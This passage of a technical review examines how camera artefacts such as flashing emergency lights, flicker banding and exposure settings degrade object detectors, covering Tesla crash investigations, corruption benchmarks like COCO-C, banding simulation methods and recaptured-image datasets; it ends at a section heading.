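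Some lights did much less harm than others. With one add-on camera and the blue lamp, Faster R-CNN detected the car with confidence above 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With the red and blue lamp, confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames. Brightness or flash pattern may explain the difference. Colour is unlikely to, because blue, yellow and red lights had similar effects in a separate test.

The researchers used the phone to study the conditions, usually from 5 metres:

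- **Darkness.** With the lights on, the lowest confidence from Faster R-CNN was 0.95 in the brightest daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. The daylight reading of 160,000 lux is suspicious, since direct midday sun gives about 100,000, but the comparison does not depend on it.
- **Exposure time.** Confidence varied more as the exposure lengthened from 1/500 to 1/30 of a second. Motion blur is an unlikely reason, because the car was parked and the phone stood still.
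- **Sensitivity.** Confidence varied less as the ISO setting rose from 300 to 3200. This is puzzling, since a higher ISO and a longer exposure both brighten the picture. If the phone automatically shortened its exposure as the ISO rose, the two tests would show the same effect, but Feldman and colleagues do not say whether it did.
- **Frame rate.** Changing it from 24 to 120 frames a second made no difference.
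- **Distance.** Average confidence was highest at 10 metres. In the worst frames at 3 and 30 metres, the detector did not find the car at all.

A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard (at 8 metres per second squared) without any delay. At that speed, a driver-assistance system would therefore have to detect the parked vehicle from further away than the longest distance tested.

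Feldman and colleagues added three object trackers to Faster R-CNN, but the confidence still fell when the lights flashed. A tracker links boxes from one frame to the next and can keep an object's position when the detector briefly misses it. It can do this without raising the detector's confidence, so measuring how often and for how long each tracker lost the car would have been a better test.

### The proposed remedy

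Feldman and colleagues tried four existing flare-removal methods on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles at night before building their own remedy. Faster R-CNN had an average confidence of 0.63 on the original videos, and all four methods lowered it, to between 0.44 and 0.59. The best result for YOLOv3 was a rise from 0.50 to 0.51. Three of the methods took about 70 milliseconds or more per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, over twice the time between frames at 30 frames a second.

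Their own system, Caracetamol, works in four steps:

1. A neural network removes the flare from the frame.
2. A copy of the detector, with further training on images of emergency lights, processes the cleaned frame.
3. The original detector processes the original frame, so that the system keeps all its usual detections.
4. The software combines the two sets of boxes.

Photographs of emergency lights at night were scarce, so the researchers added artificial lights to about 27,500 night scenes from BDD100K, a large set of driving images. A simple script that put red or blue lights in random places gave better results than a neural network that generated more realistic lights. The table compares the original detectors with the versions that used flare removal and the script's images.

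| Detector | Average confidence | Lowest confidence | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.18 → 0.59 | 51% → 100% | 24% → 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.21 → 0.45 | 71% → 95% | 28% → 61% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 47% → 56% | 23% → 21% |

Feldman and colleagues emphasise gains of 0.20 in average confidence and 0.33 in its lower bound, which are averages for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. SSD improved much less.

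For Faster R-CNN, nearly all the benefit came from the extra training, which raised average confidence to 0.80 without any flare removal. YOLOv3 needed both, since its average was 0.54 with the extra training alone and 0.48 with flare removal alone.

Higher confidence does not necessarily mean better detection. The results do not include false alarms, and a detector that became more confident about everything would show similar gains. The study also did not test a detector trained on the same driving images without the added lights, so some of the improvement may come simply from training on road scenes. YOLOv3's results also depend heavily on the threshold. The modified version is much better than the original at 0.5 but worse at 0.8.

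The reported speed is also optimistic because it leaves out the original detector in step 3. Flare removal and the retrained YOLOv3 took 26 milliseconds per frame on the RTX 3090. Running the original detector afterwards on the same processor would add about 21 milliseconds, reducing the system's speed to about 21 frames a second.

### Crashes at emergency scenes

Feldman and colleagues wanted to help explain 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles. In their experiments, they found a fault that could contribute to such a crash. But they had no access to Tesla's detector or to recordings from the crashes, and they acknowledge that the real causes may differ.

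The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its investigation in August 2021. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists 11 crashes that injured 17 people and killed one. Electrek reports that most happened after dark, at scenes with features such as emergency lights, flares or an illuminated arrow board. That fits the PaniCar results, but darkness also makes it harder for drivers to notice a stopped vehicle. The count had risen to 16 by June 2022, and CBS News' *Tesla cars involved in 16 crashes with emergency vehicles, regulators say* reports that it included crashes involving trucks with warning signs as well as emergency vehicles.

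Fortune (2022) reports that Tesla had already updated its software in autumn 2021 to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light, and that NHTSA asked why Tesla had not issued a recall. The update suggests that Tesla saw room for improvement, but does not establish what caused the crashes.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed its Autopilot investigation, covers 956 reported crashes, of which 467 were relevant. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, and Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings. NHTSA had also asked Tesla and other manufacturers how their systems detected emergency scenes, but the summary does not discuss emergency lights or camera faults. It therefore neither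 confirms nor rules out Feldman and colleagues' explanation.

### Crashes in glare and poor visibility

NHTSA opened a later investigation that deals directly with visibility in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation covers Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that also requires the driver's supervision and relies entirely on cameras.

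By March 2026 the count was nine crashes, including the fatal one. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect that its view was impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA groups glare with fog and dust, so the count does not show how many crashes resulted from light alone. The total may also be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for such crashes.

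Tesla has updated the software that recognises poor visibility. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new method, "direct photon counting", eliminates the problem of glare. The name suggests that the detector works from raw sensor readings, which could preserve contrast that a tone curve would flatten. It could not recover detail from clipped pixels or remove the photon noise that flare adds.

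NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, requires a technical description of the method, all related test results, and the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The distances would be far more useful than confidence scores from a parked car, because they could be compared with stopping distances. Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026, and NHTSA has not yet announced a conclusion. The investigation, which covers about 3.2 million cars, has reached the stage that must come before any recall (Chakraborty, 2026).

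Crashes at emergency scenes have continued. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes one in California on 13 October 2026. A Tesla drove through a motorway closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed whether FSD was on or whether the lights affected the cameras. The car's data logs could show what the system was doing before the impact.

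## Testing with images altered in software

Crash reports rarely show what the camera recorded, let alone which artefact made a detector miss an object. Testers can isolate an artefact's effect by adding it to a photograph in software and comparing the detector's results with and without it.

The tester takes a labelled test set, adds one fault to every image at several strengths, and scores the model on each altered copy of the set. The objects usually stay where they were, so the original boxes still apply. Hendrycks and Dietterich set the pattern in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a test for classifiers that applies 15 faults at five strengths each:

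- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues applied the same 15 faults to three object-detection datasets. They made COCO-C from COCO, Pascal-C from PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes-C from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. COCO-C contains 75 versions of each of 5,000 images, or 375,000 in all. They ask developers not to train on the 15 faults, which stand in for faults absent from the training data. They supply four others, such as speckle noise, for choosing settings during development.

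### Two summary scores

Seventy-five scores per detector are hard to compare, so Michaelis and colleagues reduce them to two:

mean performance under corruption = average score over all faults and strengths

relative performance = mean performance under corruption / score on clean images

If a detector has an mAP of 40 (out of 100) on clean images and averages 20 on the altered ones, its relative performance is 50%.

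In 2019, detectors kept about 30% to 65% of their clean-image scores on altered images. Faster R-CNN kept 60% on Pascal-C, 50% on COCO-C and 33% on Cityscapes-C. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes-C has many small objects. Part of the gap between Pascal-C and the other two may come from scoring, because they used mAP@50 for Pascal-C and the stricter mAP@50:95 for the others.

Relative performance can improve even when the detector loses as many points as before, or more. The table shows COCO-C results from Michaelis and colleagues and from *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), with the points lost calculated from their figures.

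| Detector | Source | Clean mAP | Average on COCO-C | Points lost | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, smallest network | Michaelis and colleagues | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN, largest network | Michaelis and colleagues | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 57% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | Michaelis and colleagues | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 65% |
| Faster R-CNN | *Suppress and Diversify* | 37.6 | 17.5 | 20.1 | 47% |
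| YOLOv5s | *Suppress and Diversify* | 39.8 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 50% |
| YOLOv8s | *Suppress and Diversify* | 46.1 | 25.5 | 20.6 | 55% |

Hybrid Task Cascade, the best detector of 2019 in this test, lost as many points on altered images as the weakest Faster R-CNN. It kept a larger percentage of its score only because it scored higher on the unaltered images. The same is true of YOLOv8s, a small detector from 2023, compared with the older designs tested alongside it. A buyer should therefore look at a detector's average score on altered images as well as the percentage it keeps.

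Neither number reveals a fault that disables the detector. If a detector scores 30 on fourteen faults and 2 on the fifteenth, its average is

(14 × 30 + 2) / 15 = 28.1.

With a clean score of 40, its relative performance is a respectable 70%, yet it is nearly blind under one of the faults.

*Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, 2024) reports tests of detectors that look for objects described in words. One of them, YOLO-World, scored 39.3 on clean COCO images. When the images were pixelated at five increasing strengths, it scored 23.4, 13.5, 4.9, 1.9 and 0.6. The average, 8.9, hides the near-total failure at the strongest pixelation. Grounding DINO, a similar detector, scored 48.4 on clean images and 9.9 at the strongest pixelation, but that comparison is doubtful. Its score had already halved at the mildest pixelation and at the mildest loss of contrast, so the clean score may come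 from a different set-up.

### Results for newer detectors

Newer designs have the same weakness. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR on COCO images with a mixture of faults. All four lost accuracy steadily as the faults grew stronger. In *VLOD-TTA* (2025), YOLO-World also became less accurate as nearly every fault in COCO-C grew stronger.

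A detector's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of fault in the image. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) reports that YOLO versions trained on COCO handled brightness changes and mild blur best, and noise and strong blur worst. *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) describes a detector that adapts to the images it receives. It averaged 26.0 on COCO-C, but its scores on individual faults ranged from 7.9 to 45.1. Its average was higher than its rivals', but on four of the fifteen faults at least one rival scored higher. For someone who expects a particular fault, a detector's score on that fault is therefore a better guide than its average.

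Results for the strongest detectors are harder to find. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mAP of about 65.5 on COCO and measures robustness on COCO-O, a set that mostly tests unusual content such as sketches and cartoons, so a good result on COCO-O is weak evidence of how well a detector handles noise or blur.

Even a score for a single fault combines the objects a detector newly misses with those it newly finds. *Differences in Detection* (2026) compares a Mask R-CNN detector's output object by object before and after adding moderate noise to COCO images. With the noise, the detector missed many objects it had found in the clean images, but it also found some it had missed.

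### The strength at which detection fails

Testing at five fixed strengths shows how much a detector's performance drops at each, but an operator may want to know when to stop relying on it. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) raised the strength of each fault until the detector's output first changed, then averaged that strength over all images. They tried every strength in order because a detector might fail at one strength and recover at a higher one.

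Across seven weather and lighting conditions, including darkness and sun flare, Faster R-CNN kept working until the simulated condition reached 71.9% of full strength on average, and the YOLO versions until about 43%. On COCO-C, however, YOLOv5s did better than Faster R-CNN. The results may differ because the two tests use different faults and Pettersen and Zhu had only 100 images, but their measure may also favour some detectors. It compares each detector with its own output on the clean image, so a detector that finds only large, easy objects has few difficult detections to lose.

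A figure such as 71.9% also depends on how full strength is defined in the software. A limit in physical units would be more useful, such as the darkest scene or shortest exposure at which the detector still finds a pedestrian.

### Sorting faults by cause

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, give each fault one label for its visible effect and another for the stage that causes it:

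- **Environment**, such as fog
- **Sensor and optics**, such as noise or poor focus
- **Image processing and compression**, such as wrong colours
- **Transfer and system**, such as a damaged cable or memory

Poor focus, motion blur and excessive noise removal all soften the image, but they have different causes. A detector that handles one may fail on another, and a shorter exposure reduces only the motion blur.

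Becker and colleagues used this scheme to organise 59 faults from three families, which they applied to COCO's 5,000 validation images. The first family contains the ImageNet-C faults and the four extra ones. The second has 24 distortions from research on how people judge image quality. The third, from 2024, has 16 faults modelled on sensor damage and image pipeline errors, such as dead pixels, wrong white balance and failing memory.

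The developers tested twelve detectors on the 2024 set and found that colour faults were especially harmful and that a high mAP on clean images did not guarantee robustness. The result on colour is plausible, but it depends on how strongly the set applies each fault. In Becker and colleagues' version, wrong colour conversion at full strength changes a pixel by roughly 91 levels out of 255, while wrong white balance changes it by only about 11. (These figures are calculated from their peak signal-to-noise ratios.) Cameras in good working order usually differ in colour by much less than 91 levels, so the result does not mean that an ordinary change of camera would be as harmful.

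The same strength setting can alter an image by different amounts in different test sets. At strength 3, Gaussian blur changes a pixel by about 18 levels in ImageNet-C and about 11 in the image-quality set. A higher setting does not always produce a stronger fault, either. The tone-curve error in the 2024 set is far milder at strength 2 than at strength 1. Five of the 24 image-quality distortions produced no measurable difference at any strength, by the same signal-to-noise measure. A detector would lose almost no accuracy on those five, which would raise its average without showing that it is robust. Before running the detector, a tester should subtract the original images from the altered ones and inspect the difference.

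However, a large change in pixel values does not always make an image difficult for a detector. At full strength, the brightness fault in ImageNet-C changes pixel values more than Gaussian noise does, but detectors usually handle it much better. Comparing pixel values is a good way to catch faults that the software applies incorrectly or at mismatched strengths, but measuring how harmful a fault is requires running the detector on the altered images.

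Becker and colleagues also list several incompatible datasets that share the name COCO-C. Michaelis and colleagues' version applies every fault at every strength to every image. Another version gives each image just one fault at one strength, so with 15 faults at five strengths, each combination gets about 67 of the 5,000 images. That may be enough for an overall average but is too few for a reliable score on one fault. The 2024 set is also called COCO-C. A COCO-C score is meaningful only if the tester reports which version they used.

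### What the usual sets leave out

ImageNet-C and the image-quality distortions contain no transfer or system faults, but the 2024 set includes some. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) adds lighting, weather, blur and sensor faults to raw camera readings instead of finished pictures, and includes a detection set called PASCAL RAW-D. None of the four lists flicker or rolling-shutter distortion.

| Set | Flicker | Rolling shutter | Aliasing |
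|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, COCO-C, Pascal-C and Cityscapes-C | No | No | Pixelation is the nearest |
| 24 image-quality distortions | No | No | Pixelation is the nearest |
| 16 sensor and pipeline faults | No | No | Faulty demosaicing is the nearest |
| PASCAL RAW-D | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Taxonomy of Becker and colleagues | Named, not tested | Named, not tested | Has a group for sampling faults, tested with pixelation |

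Pixelation is a poor substitute for moiré because it mainly removes detail and leaves blocks, while moiré adds broad false stripes. The taxonomy's term "banding" can also mislead, because it refers to the visible steps that appear in a smooth surface when a file stores too few brightness levels, not to an effect of lamps.

Becker and colleagues class flicker and rolling-shutter wobble as faults that develop over time, and their tests use single images. But both faults also leave marks in a single image, so a tester could add them to the existing test sets. Rolling-shutter distortion is harder to add because how far each object leans depends on its speed, which a photograph does not record. The tester has to choose a speed and move the true boxes along with the objects. The elastic distortion in ImageNet-C shifts parts of the picture without moving the boxes, so a detector can lose points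 for drawing a box in the right position.

Banding is easier, because it changes the brightness of each row and leaves every object where it was.

### A simulated banding test

The tester first calculates how bright each row should be, using the formulas for flickering light given earlier and averaging over the exposure. Four settings need to vary:

| Setting | Values for a first test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
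| Flicker frequency | 100 and 120 Hz for mains lamps | Spacing of the bands |
| Phase | Eight steps of 45 degrees | Which rows are dark |
| Exposure time | 1, 2, 5, 8.33 and 10 milliseconds | Strength of the bands |
| Steady light divided by flickering light (k) | 0, 1, 3 and 9 | Strength of the bands |

These values give 2 × 8 × 5 × 4 = 320 versions of each image, so 500 test images produce 160,000 pictures, fewer than half as many as in COCO-C. A test for PWM lamps would also vary the duty cycle and include frequencies from 90 Hz upwards.

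If a 100 Hz lamp's output follows a sine wave down to zero and there is an equal amount of steady light (k = 1), the darkest row has 51% of its proper brightness at an exposure of 1 millisecond and 68% at 5 milliseconds. An exposure of 10 milliseconds is a useful check because the bands disappear, so any change in the detections must come from an error in the simulation.

The range of k should cover scenes with a lot of steady light. Qu and colleagues used values from 0 to 1 for their simulated images, so the flickering lamp always provided at least half the light. That suited their aim, which was to train software to remove severe flicker, but an office near a window could easily have a k of 3 or more.

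The tester should count the objects lost at one or more phases as well as the average number lost, because the average doesn't show whether a detector would miss an object for a whole recording. At 30 frames a second, the bands from a 120 Hz lamp stay still, so the phase is the same in every frame. If a detector misses a motionless pedestrian at two of the eight phases, the average loss is 25%, but in a quarter of recordings the detector would miss the pedestrian in every frame. Grouping the objects by height would show whether tall or short ones are lost more often.

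For video, the flicker's phase must advance by the right amount between frames. At 30 frames a second, that is 120 degrees for a 100 Hz lamp and zero for a 120 Hz lamp. *VDFP* instead moves its bands across the picture at a constant speed, sideways as well as up or down. This is reasonable for varied training images of filmed screens, but bands from a ceiling lamp move only in the direction of the readout, at a rate set by the lamp and the camera.

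### Where to add the bands

The most serious mistake is to darken the finished picture. A lamp's flicker changes the light before the camera applies its tone curve, so the simulation has to change the brightness at that stage too. Suppose a surface is at level 200 out of 255 and a band halves the light falling on it. With the common tone curve described earlier (a power of 1/2.2), the correct level is

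200 × 0.5^(1/2.2) = 146.

Halving the finished value gives 100 instead, which corresponds to only 22% of the original light. A detector could fail this test and still work well under the real lamp.

*Combined Flicker-banding and Moiré Removal for Screen-Captured Images* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake when simulating bands on photographs of screens. It uses a neural network to convert each finished picture into an estimate of the raw readings, multiplies those by a pattern of bands, and converts the result back. A tester could use the same method with row brightnesses calculated for a particular lamp and camera. A tester who has the true raw readings can skip the first conversion.

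The order of the remaining steps also matters:

1. Convert the picture to raw or approximately linear values.
2. Multiply each row by its calculated brightness.
3. Add the noise that a darker row would have, and clip values that are too bright.
4. Apply the tone curve and the rest of the image processing.
5. Compress the picture.
6. Resize it for the detector.

Testers who darken part of an image in software can easily overlook the need to add noise. A pixel that collects 400 photons has noise of about 20 photons, or 5%. If a dark band leaves a quarter of the light, a real camera collects 100 photons with noise of 10, or 10%. Multiplying the recorded value by a quarter reduces the noise to 5, so the simulated band is less noisy than a real one. The tester can correct this by adding random noise with a variance of 100 − 25 = 75, plus some readout noise.

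Adding bands after compression causes a similar error, because it keeps faint detail that a compressor might have discarded inside a dark band. Most dataset photographs have already been compressed once, and the simulation compresses them again. To separate the effect of this second compression from that of the bands, the tester should put the clean images through all six steps with every row at its normal brightness, and use the result as the reference.

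The simulated bands can also be spaced wrongly if the photograph has been resized. If a dataset photograph 480 rows tall came from the example camera, each of its rows covers 2.25 rows of the sensor, or 33.75 microseconds. Bands from a 100 Hz lamp should be 296 rows apart. Using the sensor's row time of 15 microseconds would space them 667 rows apart, more than the picture's height. Cropped or rotated photographs need a similar correction, because the bands follow the sensor's rows.

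A single value of k for the whole picture is a rough approximation, because a desk directly below the lamp gets a lot of its light and the view through a window gets none. Masks for windows and other light sources would help, but the objects to be detected must have bands, which rules out some ready-made images. Qu and colleagues, for example, added motion to their dataset by pasting people filmed against a green screen onto real flickering backgrounds. Only the background has bands, so a detector could find the person more easily than it would under a real lamp.

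Tests should not use bands from screens as a substitute for bands from lamps. *RIFLE* (2025), a paper on removing bands from photographs of screens, describes screen bands as stronger and more complex than lamp bands, and not limited to horizontal stripes. A warehouse detector should be tested on the plain horizontal bands from its ceiling lamps, while one that reads electronic signs may need testing on both kinds.

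Finally, the tester should compare the simulation with a real photograph. A photograph of a plain grey wall under a flickering lamp is enough to check the spacing and depth of the bands, row by row, but testing whether the detector makes the same mistakes under simulated and real flicker requires photographs of real objects.

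## Testing with images taken by real cameras

A photograph of a real object under a real lamp contains every artefact the camera produces, at its true strength. But other things usually change between photographs, so it can be hard to tell which change made a model fail. Testers can keep the scene constant by displaying or printing pictures from an existing dataset and photographing them under different settings. These recaptured images keep their original labels, and any difference between them comes from the light, the camera or the display.

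### ImageNet-ES

Baek and colleagues used this method to build ImageNet-ES in 2024. They took 2,000 pictures of 200 kinds of object from ImageNet, showed them on a television in a dark room, and photographed them 202,000 times with one Canon camera. They varied the ISO, shutter speed (exposure time) and aperture, and switched two ceiling lamps on or off. Half of the pictures form a test set with 27 manual settings and five auto exposure shots under each lighting condition:

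1,000 × 2 × (27 + 5) = 64,000 photographs.

The other half form a validation set with 64 manual settings.

ResNet-50 labelled 86.3% of the original test pictures correctly, but only 32.2% under auto exposure and 50.2% on average over all the manual settings. The largest DINOv2 model scored 94.7%, 84.3% and 79.6% on the same three measures.

The manual averages depend heavily on which settings the researchers chose. A photograph's brightness is proportional to ISO × exposure time / (f-number)², where a higher f-number means a narrower aperture. By this formula, the brightest of the 27 settings produces about 160,000 times the brightness of the darkest, so some photographs are bound to be nearly white or nearly black. The table shows some of Baek and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 with the lamps on. The relative brightness values are calculated from the settings.

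| ISO | Exposure time (s) | Aperture | Relative brightness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1/1000 | f/16 | 0.006 | 1.6% |
| 250 | 1/1000 | f/5 | 0.06 | 57.9% |
| 250 | 1/60 | f/5 | 1 | 79.0% |
| 16,000 | 1/1000 | f/9 | 1.2 | 79.3% |
| 250 | 1/4 | f/16 | 1.5 | 79.3% |
| 250 | 1/4 | f/5 | 15 | 49.1% |
| 16,000 | 1/4 | f/5 | 960 | 0.6% |

The three middle rows have similar brightness and almost the same accuracy, although the camera settings are very different. At ISO 16,000 the sensor collected about 1/79 as much light as in the row below, so the picture must have been much noisier. The noise probably did little harm because a classifier works on a small version of the picture, and shrinking a 26-megapixel photograph averages out most of the noise. The test also lacks motion blur from long exposures and partial defocus from wide apertures, because the camera photographed flat, motionless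 pictures. ImageNet-ES is therefore mainly a test of brightness, and provides little evidence about how noise affects the detection of small objects.

Auto exposure did surprisingly badly, scoring below the average of settings that include many useless ones. ResNet-50 scored 34.4% under auto exposure with the lamps on. Manual settings gave similar scores when the picture was roughly 25 times brighter, or 20 times darker, than in the third row. Overexposure seems likelier than underexposure, because the camera measured the light over its whole frame, and a dark room around the picture would make it lengthen the exposure. This would also explain why accuracy was lower (30.0%) with the lamps off. However, Baek and colleagues found that the best settings for the models sometimes gave pictures that looked too light to people, which fits this explanation less well. If the explanation is correct,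 the 32.2% partly reflects the dark room, and auto exposure would do better in an evenly lit street.

### From a screen to prints

A screen produces its own light, so the ceiling lamps made little difference. ResNet-50 averaged 50.2% over the manual settings whether the lamps were on or off. A screen also can't reproduce the brightness of a real headlamp, and a flat picture has no surfaces that cast shadows or reflect a lamp into the lens. Photographs of screens can also have moiré patterns and faint bands.

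When the exposure is right, however, photographing a screen lowers the models' scores fairly little. At the best of the 27 settings, ResNet-50 scored 80.1%, about 6 points below its score on the originals, and the largest DINOv2 model lost half a point.

In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed the same 1,000 test pictures on A4 sheets and photographed the prints, so that the room's light would matter more. They used the same 27 manual settings and five auto exposure shots under each of six lighting conditions, which produced the 192,000 photographs of ImageNet-ES Diverse. The lighting conditions differ only in the brightness of the left and right lamps, so the set does not compare, say, LEDs with fluorescent tubes.

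The table gives the percentage of correct labels on both sets.

| Model | Originals | Screen, auto exposure | Screen, all manual | Prints, auto exposure | Prints, all manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50 with more training data and software augmentation | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 36.2 | 23.6 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 33.6 | 21.4 |
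| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
| OpenCLIP, largest version tested | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2, largest version tested | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 62.8 | 35.3 |

The manual averages are much lower for prints, mainly because the settings suit them less well. A print only reflects the lamps' light, so short exposures leave it very dark. When Baek and colleagues took nine photographs of each print at 1/1000 of a second and used the one ResNet-18 was most confident about, the model labelled only 2.9% of the prints correctly. The auto exposure columns are a fairer comparison, and every model did worse on the prints there too.

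A model's score on ordinary pictures only roughly predicted its score on recaptured ones. SwinV2-B has about seven times as many parameters as EfficientNet-B3 and scored higher on the originals, but it scored slightly lower in all four columns for recaptured pictures. The two largest models scored highest throughout, which may be due to their size, their very large training sets or both.

OpenCLIP is a vision-language model, trained on pictures paired with text, and labels a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible objects. This training did not protect a smaller model of this kind, CLIP, from bad exposure. In *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026), CLIP labelled 87.6% of the original pictures correctly, but under auto exposure only 49.0% of the photographs of the screen and 37.7% of the photographs of prints.

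Both datasets test classifiers on photographs from a single camera model. Neither systematically varies flicker or object movement, so they can't be used to measure how banding or objects that appear to lean affect a detector. Baek and colleagues ran two detectors on a few of the photographs as examples, but they note that labelled detection datasets with controlled camera settings do not yet exist.

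### Natural test sets for detectors

Researchers test detectors on photographs and videos of real scenes, where several things usually change at once. Mao, Chen and colleagues collected 6,782 pictures from the internet for *COCO-O* and labelled 26,624 objects in them, using COCO's 80 object categories. The pictures fall into six groups: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches.

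A detector that does well on COCO usually does well on COCO-O too. To separate this general ability from robustness, Mao and colleagues plotted the two scores of 11 older detectors against each other and fitted a straight line. Its slope was 0.45, so an extra point on COCO goes with just under half a point on COCO-O. They define effective robustness as the distance above or below this line:

effective robustness = COCO-O score − 0.45 × COCO score.

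A Faster R-CNN with a mAP of 37.4 on COCO scored 16.4 on COCO-O, slightly below the 16.8 expected from its COCO score. When Mao and colleagues replaced its backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, with a newer one called PVTv2-B2, its COCO score rose to 45.6. Its COCO-O score rose to 24.9, about 4 points above the expected score of about 20.5. Changing other parts of the detector made much less difference.

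A detector with higher effective robustness does not always find more in unusual pictures. The transformer-based detector DETR scored 17.1 on COCO-O and RetinaNet scored 16.6, yet DETR's effective robustness was −1.8 and RetinaNet's was +0.2, because DETR's higher COCO score raised the COCO-O score predicted for it. Someone choosing between the two for unusual pictures should therefore compare their COCO-O scores. Effective robustness is more useful for studying which changes to a detector help by more than its COCO score predicts. However, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a detector trained on a vast collection of web pictures may score well because the collection included many cartoons and sketches.

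Five of the six groups change the object itself, and only the 961 bad-weather pictures resemble a camera or lighting problem. Faster R-CNN scored 25.1 on these pictures, 12.3 points below its COCO score. The camera caused only part of the drop, because fog reduces contrast before the light reaches the lens, snow can hide part of an object, and the pictures show different objects from those in COCO.

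The driving dataset BDD100K records the weather and time of day for its images, so a tester can score a detector separately on day and night. Night images have more noise, motion blur and flare, but they also show different traffic, with headlamps on and perhaps fewer pedestrians, so a lower score at night may not be due to the artefacts alone. The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC) reduces this difference in content by pairing each image taken at night or in fog, rain or snow with one of the same place in good conditions. The buildings and road match, although the vehicles and people usually do not. ACDC was designed for models that label every pixel, so testing a detector on it may require extra labels.

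Exact shares for the camera and the scene are not available, but the design of each dataset gives a rough idea.

| Test set | What the camera and light change | What the scene changes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES | Almost everything, mainly brightness | Nothing |
| ImageNet-ES Diverse | Almost everything, mainly brightness | Nothing |
| COCO-O, bad weather | Some of the contrast and brightness | Much: fog, snow cover, different objects |
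| COCO-O, other groups | Very little | Almost everything |
| Night driving | Much: noise, blur, flare, exposure | Much: traffic, headlamps, often the place |
| Paired driving images | Much | Less, because the place is the same |

A tester can use the averaging test described earlier to measure how much camera noise contributes to the detector's failures in a particular place. If the detector still misses a parked car in the average of 100 night frames, something other than noise, such as clipping, flare or the scene itself, is causing the miss.

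### Neighbouring video frames

A model's answer can differ from one video frame to the next even when nothing seems to change. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues picked one frame from each of 3,139 videos and up to ten frames on each side of it. Reviewers discarded neighbouring frames that looked noticeably different, for instance because the object had moved or become blurred. The remaining frames were all within about 0.3 seconds of the chosen one.

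Shankar and colleagues scored each model on the chosen frame alone, and then on the worst frame in each group. The median drop for their classifiers was 16 percentage points on one set of videos and 10 on the other. CLIP was steadier, with drops of 6.1 and 6.7 points. For three detectors, the median drop in mAP was 14 points. One of them, Faster R-CNN, fell from 62.8 to 48.8. When Shankar and colleagues ignored wrong labels and scored only the position of the boxes, its score still fell from 76.6 to 64.2, so the box positions were unstable as well as the labels.

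These drops sound worse than the errors in a typical frame because one bad frame is enough to fail a whole group. Suppose a classifier is right about the chosen frame and has an independent 1% chance of error on each of 20 neighbours. The chance that it gets all of them right is

0.99^20 = 82%.

An error rate of 1% per frame would therefore lower the score by 18%. Real errors tend to cluster in consecutive frames, so the true rate per frame is probably higher than this calculation suggests. The effect of these errors depends on the application, since a tracker may bridge one missed frame but a system that acts on a single picture can't.

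The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but video compression, noise, slight movement and aliasing inside the network could all contribute. Shankar and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on images with noise, blur, contrast changes or JPEG compression added in software. Their median drops were 15.6 and 16.6 points, no better than those of classifiers trained without these changes. Any test that compares a clean picture with a faulty one therefore needs to allow for the changes that occur between two clean pictures.

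### Whether software tests predict real results

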